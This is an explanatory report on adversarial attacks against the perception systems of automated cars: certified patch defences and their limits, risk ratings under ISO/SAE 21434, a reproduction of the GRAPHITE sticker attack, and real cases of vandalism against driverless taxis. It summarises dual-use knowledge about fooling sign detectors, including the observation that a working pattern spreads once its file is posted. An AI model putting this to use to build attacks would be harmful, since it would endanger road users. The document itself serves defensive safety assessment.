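Checking the 666 maskings for a PatchCleanser certificate requires an unaltered photograph and its correct label, and a car approaching a doctored sign has neither. The 62.1% is therefore an estimate, based on test photographs, of how often the defence will hold, and the software can't determine whether the guarantee applies to the frame it has just recorded. *MRCert*, published in October 2026, addresses this problem by certifying patched images after deployment.

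### Proofs over rotation, scaling and brightness

A patch certificate covers many alterations to one photograph. Other proofs keep the object fixed and cover a range of changes to the photograph, such as rotating, enlarging or brightening it.

One method, called DeepG, calculates limits on the pixel values. If an image rotates by up to 2°, a point 100 pixels from the centre moves by up to about 3.5 pixels, so a pixel at the edge of a stop sign may change from red to the colour of the background. DeepG bounds each pixel between two simple functions of the angle, and a verifier can then check the network over the whole range of angles. These functions keep the pixels roughly consistent with one another. If each pixel could vary separately over its full range, the check would include images that no rotation can produce, with the edge of the sign red in some places and missing in others.

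*TSS* (2020), short for transformation-specific smoothing, relies on repeated classification instead. For brightness, the software adds a random shift to the whole image, classifies the result, repeats this many times and returns the most common answer. Suppose the shifts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 20$ levels and the classifier answers "stop" in a share $q = 0.9$ of all possible draws. In the worst case, the failing 10% all lie at one end of the curve, beyond $1.28\,\sigma$. If the real scene becomes brighter, the whole curve moves towards the failures, but they don't reach half of the draws until it has moved by

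$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q) = 20 \times 1.28 \approx 26 \text{ levels},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share of the bell curve into a number of standard deviations. The answer therefore remains "stop" for any uniform change smaller than that, ignoring pixels that reach pure black or white. Software can only estimate the 90% from a sample, so the guarantee comes with a confidence level, such as 99.9%. Rotation and scaling need an additional step, because computing the pixels of a turned image involves blending neighbouring pixels, and turning an image twice doesn't give exactly the same result as turning it once by the total angle.

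These guarantees cover changes to an existing picture, which only approximate changes on a road. Enlarging a photograph doesn't add the detail that a closer camera would record, and a uniform change in brightness doesn't reproduce a shadow across half a sign. The guarantees also don't cover stickers, so a network that provably recognises a clean stop sign at every angle up to 10° may still fail when someone alters the sign.

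In principle, a tester could combine the two kinds of proof by verifying each of PatchCleanser's 666 masked images over a range of brightness. If each image were allowed 100 seconds, the time limit for the small transformers in the verification competition, one photograph would take up to 18.5 hours.

### Attacks outside the assumed set

These proofs cover every attack in a defined set, but an attacker need not stay within that set. Xiang and Valtchanov's team write that they "cannot certify robustness against an unknown/unbounded attack capability." The value of the proofs therefore depends on how easily an attacker can mount an attack outside the set.

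A proof that covers patches up to a certain size doesn't apply if an attacker uses a bigger sticker. If the software crops the image to a 76 cm stop sign, a patch covering 2% of the cropped image corresponds to a square sticker with sides of about 11 cm. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet falls to 46.1% for a patch covering 8% of the image and to 20.5% for one covering a quarter.

If the software processes the whole frame, the patch fills more of it as the car approaches. The camera in the earlier example has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. If its frames are 1,280 by 720 pixels, a billboard measuring 6 by 4 feet covers about 0.4% of the frame at 25 m and 2.4% at 10 m. It exceeds 1% at about 16 m, so a proof for patches of up to 1% of the frame would stop applying just before a car at 30 mph has to brake.

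An attacker can also use more than one patch. The black and white stickers in the RP2 experiments were separate pieces, and a single mask large enough to hide them all might leave little of the sign visible. PatchCleanser can handle two patches, but the tester then has to check combinations of up to four masks. With 36 masks, that means 66,711 maskings instead of the 666 needed for one patch. On a sample of 500 ImageNet photographs, Xiang and Mahloujifar's team certified 45.8% against two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against one patch of 2%.

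Whether the proof covers an attack depends more on the area the attack affects than on its material. A small projected pattern is covered, because the proof allows any pixels inside the square. A shadow over the whole sign, a film on the lens or camouflage paint on an entire car is not. A traffic cone with an altered shape is also not covered, because a mask that hides the alteration also hides the cone, and a proof about camera images doesn't extend to lidar. Even a small patch can break the assumption that only pixels inside the square change if it is bright enough to make the camera darken the rest of the frame.

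The proof assumes that the correct answer doesn't depend on what is inside the small region being masked. That is true of a sticker, but not of a written command that the car is supposed to read, which can also fit inside such a region. A mask hides both a genuine roadworks sign, which the car has to obey, and a fake one, which it has to ignore.

### From certified frames to a certified stop

Even if the attacker stays within the set, certifying one frame doesn't guarantee that the car stops, but it may not be necessary to certify every frame. A tester could record an approach to an unaltered sign and try to certify each frame against hiding attacks. With Apollo's tracker settings, four certified frames in a row would be enough if they came early and there was no later run of six uncertified frames. No patch within the size limit could then make the tracker lose the sign before the car had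 to brake.

None of the patch defences described here has such a proof. Such a proof would apply only to the recorded approach, and a guarantee that the car stops would also have to cover the planner and the brakes. Xiang and Valtchanov's team found that larger objects are easier to certify. A sign appears largest in the last few metres, so the available certificates may come when the car is already too close to stop at the line.

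## Assessing risk by feasibility and severity

Manufacturers have to decide whether a car is safe enough to sell, although nobody can test it against every doctored sign or prove that none will fool it. One way to decide is to list the ways a perception network can fail, judge how much harm each failure could do and how easily it could happen, and work on the worst combinations of the two first.

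### Fourteen concerns about perception networks

Engineers at Bosch, a large supplier of car parts, drew up such a list. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) lists nine "safety concerns". *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) expands the list to fourteen, in four categories.

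| Category | Concerns |
|---|---|
| Open world | Nobody can specify the driving environment in full; the data cover only part of it; the world changes over time |
| Data | Test data leak into training; labels are poor; the data are biased; development data differ from what the car records |
| Network | Training choices have side effects; confidence values are unreliable; small input changes cause large errors (brittleness); people can't follow how the network reaches its output |
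| Evaluation | Intended, specified and actual behaviour differ; scores ignore what matters for safety; behaviour in rare cases is unknown |

A safety concern is an underlying cause of failure, such as a neural network's brittleness. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a doctored stop sign. Brittleness leaves a weakness in the network, an adversarial patch triggers it, the detector misses the sign, and the car may drive through the junction. Listing safety concerns is useful because the same error can have different causes. A detector might also miss a stop sign because its training data lacked that design, and filling that gap won't necessarily help against a patch.

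Both papers treat adversarial attacks as one form of brittleness, alongside errors caused by noise and weather. Only Willers and colleagues compare physical attacks with digital ones. They argue that physical attacks scale considerably better because the attacker can change the surroundings without hacking into a vehicle. They call an attack on the stored pixels "probably a neglectable threat model".

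That is reasonable if the attacker has to tamper with cars one at a time. But *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Hamon and Junklewitz, 2023) points out that someone who broke into a manufacturer's firmware servers could attack a whole fleet digitally. A sticker affects only the cars that pass it, so digital attacks could do more damage overall, even though they are harder to start.

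Willers and colleagues want developers to state a threat model, justify it for their product and then choose defences. In 2020 they considered only two defences at least partly effective and reasonably well accepted. One trains the network on the strongest attacks that projected gradient descent can find, and developers can adapt it to sticker attacks. The other trains the network with proven bounds, but takes much longer. A separate network could also monitor for attacks and alert the rest of the car, though an attacker could target that network too.

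Abrecht and colleagues leave mitigation mostly to later work. They name adversarial training and sensor fusion as options but warn that adversarial training can make a network perform worse on ordinary images.

Neither paper provides a way to determine when a developer has done enough. Willers and colleagues write that it remains an open question when a concern is sufficiently mitigated, since in many cases no analysis yields the right threshold. Abrecht and colleagues describe risk as typically the product of severity and exposure, or how often a situation occurs. A developer can estimate exposure to fog from weather records, but no comparable records exist for adversarial stickers.

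### Rating effort instead of frequency

Automotive security engineers replace exposure with attack feasibility, a rating of how easily someone could carry out the attack. They do this in a threat analysis and risk assessment, or TARA, which the standard ISO/SAE 21434 sets out. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, describe the steps, which for a stop sign might look like this:

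1. Name what needs protecting: the correct detection of stop signs.
2. Describe the damage: the car enters a junction without stopping and hits someone.
3. Describe the threat: somebody hides the sign from the detector.
4. List the attack paths, such as designing, printing and attaching a sticker.
5. Rate the impact from negligible to severe, and the feasibility of each path from very low to high.
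6. Combine the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5, then avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

The standard gives three example methods for rating feasibility but doesn't prescribe one. The most detailed adds up points for five factors, and a higher total means a harder attack.

| Factor | Example values |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
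| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

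### An illustration: the sticker on a stop sign

The points in the next table are illustrative judgements on the standard's scale, not published ratings. They assume an expert who designs a transfer attack from public information. A street sign is easy to reach, and a printer and a graphics card count as standard equipment.

| Attack path | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
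|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design a sticker in four weeks | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 | High |
| The same, with a test car counted as specialised equipment | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 15 | Medium |
| Design a sticker in six weeks | 17 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 24 | Low |
| The same, with the test car | 17 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 28 | Very low |
| Copy a published design that works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | High |

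Two extra weeks of work lower the feasibility rating from high to low, because the points for time jump from 4 to 17 after the first month. If the impact is severe, the standard's example matrix gives the first four rows risk values of 5, 4, 3 and 2. A manufacturer could justify almost any priority for the sticker by choosing among defensible assumptions.

Breier and Hou found the same problem when they rated attacks on a car's electronics. One attack, which uses an electromagnetic pulse to disturb a security check, received all four ratings, depending on who the attacker was and whether somebody had already published the method. They also cite earlier work on machine-learning models in automated driving, which concluded that a single value can't express the attacker's effort.

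The other two example methods are steadier but cruder. One looks only at how the attacker reaches the target, and rates network attacks high, adjacent ones medium, local ones low and physical ones very low. The other borrows four scores from CVSS, a common rating system for software flaws, and multiplies them:

$$E = 8.22 \cdot V \cdot C \cdot P \cdot U.$$

$V$ depends on how the attacker reaches the target, $C$ on the complexity of the attack, $P$ on the privileges it needs, and $U$ on whether a user must act. For a physical attack, $V$ is 0.20 and the product of the other three is at most 0.556. $E$ therefore never exceeds 0.91, and the standard rates anything up to 1.05 as very low.

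Both methods would give every physical attack the lowest rating, even one that is very easy to copy. A sticker on a sign may not count as physical in this sense, because the attacker touches the sign and not the car. An analyst who classed the attack as "adjacent" under the simpler method would rate it medium.

A better approach would be to rate the work of creating an attack separately from the work of repeating it. Breier and Hou note that security certification for smart cards makes this distinction, but ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't. In the illustration, creating the sticker in six weeks scores 24, but repeating it scores 1. The first score indicates how long a manufacturer may have before the attack appears, and the second indicates how quickly it could spread afterwards.

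Breier and Hou also propose that a manufacturer get no credit for a product's resistance to a hardware attack until it has evidence of that resistance. Applied to signs, the rule would require a manufacturer to print some published patterns and drive past them before concluding that they won't transfer to its own detector.

### How severe is a missed sign?

Impact looks easier to rate than feasibility. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) explains that analysts score safety, financial, operational and privacy effects separately. These scores don't depend on the particular product, so analysts need only a general understanding of the threat and of how people use the system.

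That last claim is doubtful for perception attacks, because the harm depends on whether a driver is watching and how the rest of the car's software handles the error. Curran and colleagues observe that attack studies seldom establish whether the car would do anything dangerous, and that the few that do cover a narrow range of scenarios. A cautious analyst would rate the impact as severe until tests of the whole vehicle justified a lower rating.

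If the analyst rates every perception error as severe, the ratings no longer help to decide which errors to fix first. Willers and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 30 km/h that fails to detect a pedestrian 500 m away. This error in all likelihood makes no difference to safety.

### What standards and regulations leave open

ISO 21448, the standard for the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken. The doctored sign fits that description. According to Abrecht and colleagues, the standard requires manufacturers to check that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable and to keep monitoring cars once they are on the road.

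However, the 2022 edition excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope. A safety team could therefore leave a deliberate attack to the security team, which might also leave it out because nobody has broken into the car. Abrecht and colleagues avoid this gap by treating the patch as a triggering condition like any other, but an engineer who follows the standard's scope strictly doesn't have to do the same.

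ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles published in December 2024, covers wrong outputs from AI components as well as faults. Abrecht and colleagues wrote before its publication that the safety-concern approach had inspired it. A developer can use such a framework to organise an argument about brittleness, but must still choose the attacks and decide how much robustness is enough.

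In countries that apply UN Regulation 155, manufacturers can't obtain type approval, the official permission to sell a model, without a cybersecurity management system and a risk assessment of the vehicle. The regulation's Annex 5 lists threats that the assessment must consider. Breier and Hou cite its entries on stolen cryptographic keys, debugging ports left over from development and tampered electronics, all of which concern the car itself and not the street around it. The regulation sets no maximum success rate for attacks that use doctored signs. Type approval is therefore evidence that a manufacturer has a process for assessing such attacks, but only weak evidence that the car resists them.

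ISO/SAE 21434 also gives an example method for rating, from 1 to 4, how thorough the security work should be. It assigns physical attacks level 1 when the impact is moderate or major and level 2 when it is severe, the lowest level it gives for each of those impacts. A follow-up document, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, develops these levels and adds a target for how hard an attack should be once defences are in place. It was still in the process of publication in October 2026.

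### Trying to reproduce a published attack

If ratings depend so heavily on the effort required, it helps to measure that effort. Acting as security analysts, Hamon and Junklewitz of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tried to reproduce the white-box version of GRAPHITE, a published method for designing patches that fool sign classifiers.

GRAPHITE starts with a patch that typically covers the whole image and optimises it over 100 versions of a photograph with different viewpoints and lighting. Once the attack succeeds on at least 80% of them, GRAPHITE removes the areas of the patch that contribute least and optimises again. It repeats this until the attack fails, then keeps the last patch that worked.

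The researchers wrote their own version from the paper and the public code. They had to fix problems in the code, which contained some settings documented nowhere else. Their patched images differed from the originals by an average of only a few of the 256 brightness levels. They then measured how often the patches fooled the classifier on ten kinds of German road sign.

| Test of the patches | Average success |
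|---|---|
| Published result | 77.53% |
| Own version, same transformations | 75.37% |
| Own version, no transformations | 68.44% |
| Own version, different transformations | 54.97% |

The attack was reproducible, but its success rate fell by about 20 percentage points when the test used transformations outside the original design. It also did worse on untransformed images than on images with the original transformations. Hamon and Junklewitz took both results as signs that the patches fit one set of transformations too closely.

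A separate digital test simulated errors in printing and placing the patch, as well as changes in the scene. The starting success rate was 0.70. Brightening the image cut it to 0.35, and a change of perspective alone cut it to 0.23. Combining the change of perspective with a 5° rotation of the patch, a shift in its hue, and higher image brightness and saturation cut the rate to 0.07. Other combinations gave rates between 0.13 and 0.18. The 0.07 result came from strong changes applied together, so it is closer to an unfavorable case for the attacker than to an average one. Results also varied greatly with the sign and the wrong label the attacker wanted.

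Finally, the team printed patches on A4 paper, attached them to a real European stop sign in a laboratory and photographed it. Some photographs fooled the classifier, but slightly changing the camera's angle and direction could undo the attack. Angle and distance mattered much more than lighting, which had made a greater difference in the digital test. Despite their expertise in AI and cybersecurity, the researchers never found a stable way to produce physical patches. They concluded that such attacks can't easily be carried out on real roads without significant resources and knowledge, and that this would realistically lower any threat assessment for now.

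The attackers in this study had full access to their target, a basic classifier, which makes their failure more significant. But part of the attack's fragility probably comes from GRAPHITE, which trims a patch until just before it stops working and so leaves little margin for a bad print or an awkward angle. The team also had limited time and did not attempt an exhaustive study, so the result is better evidence of what a competent newcomer can do than of what a determined specialist can do.

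There is also a direct counterexample in which two of the attacks that Wang and colleagues reproduced hid a stop sign from a production car in every run, without access to its software. None of the three methods had public code, so the team rebuilt them from the papers and consulted the original researchers. On research models, two of the three rebuilt attacks came within about three percentage points of their published success rates, and the third exceeded its published rate by 24 points.

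These results are consistent if creating an attack and repeating it are rated separately. Building a working attack took specialists, and most of the combinations they tried on cars failed. But once a pattern works on a car, anyone with the file can print it. A manufacturer that lowered its feasibility rating because of the Joint Research Centre's experience would have to raise it once somebody posted such a file.

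### Removing the sign instead

In the illustration, copying a published sticker scores 1 point, and so does putting a bag over the sign, which requires no design work at all. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* raised this objection in 2018. Its authors included Ian Goodfellow, who had helped bring adversarial perturbations to wide attention four years earlier. The paper includes a photograph of a sign lying on the ground, where it goes undetected in any light, from any angle and at any distance.

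Security engineers would draw this as an attack tree. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues, 2023) explains that the attacker's goal is the root and that branches joined by "or" are alternative ways to reach it. If the goal is to make a car fail to stop at a junction, the bag and the sticker are two such branches. ISO/SAE 21434 gives the example of rating the whole threat by its most feasible path. The bag already makes that rating high, so the sticker does not change it. Breier and Hou call it path dominance when a simpler path makes a specialist evaluation of a sophisticated one irrelevant.

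Manufacturers can also use dominance to decide what to defend against first. A car that uses a map of permanent stop signs to cope with a missing sign will often cope with a hidden one too. The 2018 paper adds that a detector isn't obviously better if it resists tiny perturbations but reads ordinary signs less well.

But one path dominates another only if both serve the same goal, and an attacker may want more than a car that doesn't stop. A subtle sticker is easier to deny and may stay up longer, a point conceded in the 2018 paper. However, *The Outline of Deception* (2025) notes that patches tend to cover the sign's main content, and that keeping them in place for long without detection remains a significant challenge.

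An attacker might also want to harm only some road users. Covering or removing a sign endangers everyone, whereas a sticker can leave human drivers unaffected and make one company's cars look dangerous. *SLAP* (2020) uses a projector to target particular vehicles. It argues that a permanent patch would fool every passing car and make passengers suspicious. The projector needs only a line of sight to the sign, and the attacker can switch it off.

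Scale is a weaker reply, because an attacker who can print a hundred stickers from one file can also buy a hundred bags. Stickers have an advantage at scale mainly when the damage has to go unnoticed at many junctions at once.

The objection also applies to appearing attacks. Removing a sign can't create one, but there are other simple equivalents. The 2018 paper mentions that shops sell T-shirts with road signs printed on them, and anyone can hold up a real stop sign. The optimised pattern adds disguise. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) describes pedestrians whose T-shirts carry patterns hidden in an ordinary-looking image. The car's software detects a stop sign when the pedestrians stand close together, but not after they move apart. In several tests, however, the detector often detected a stop sign without the car stopping.

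The objection justifies giving subtle stickers on stop signs a low priority as long as the car can't yet cope with a missing sign. It has much less force against attacks that hide a vehicle, so a manufacturer can't use it to leave camouflage paint or patterned clothing out of the assessment.

### What people have done to automated vehicles

Most known cases of interference support the view that attackers choose the simplest method. In Chandler, Arizona, people threw stones at Waymo's test vans and slashed a tyre. In July 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. A crowd in the same city vandalised and burned a Waymo car in February 2024, and protesters in Los Angeles set several alight in June 2025.

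None of these people used an optimised perturbation. The traffic cone comes closest to a perception attack, because it stopped the car without damaging it, but the car was responding to a real object. Using the cone required no knowledge of neural networks, and anyone who saw a video of it could do the same.

Researchers created the optimised patterns known to have fooled production cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* claims that its attack consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real-world driving conditions. Wang and colleagues tested their attack in an empty car park and reported their findings to the manufacturer. None of the studies discussed here documents malicious use of an optimised perturbation in public traffic. Hamon and Junklewitz found no empirical basis for claims about what would motivate attackers or whether an attack would be worth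 the effort.

This absence is some evidence that the attacks are currently unattractive. It is weaker evidence about the future, because few cars have acted on signs without a driver to correct them, and the rewards for an attacker may grow with the number of driverless taxis. An attack could also go unrecognised. Police who found a stickered stop sign after a collision would see ordinary vandalism on a sign that anyone could read. To find out whether the stickers contributed to the collision, an investigator would need the camera frames from the car's approach and the version of the software it was running.
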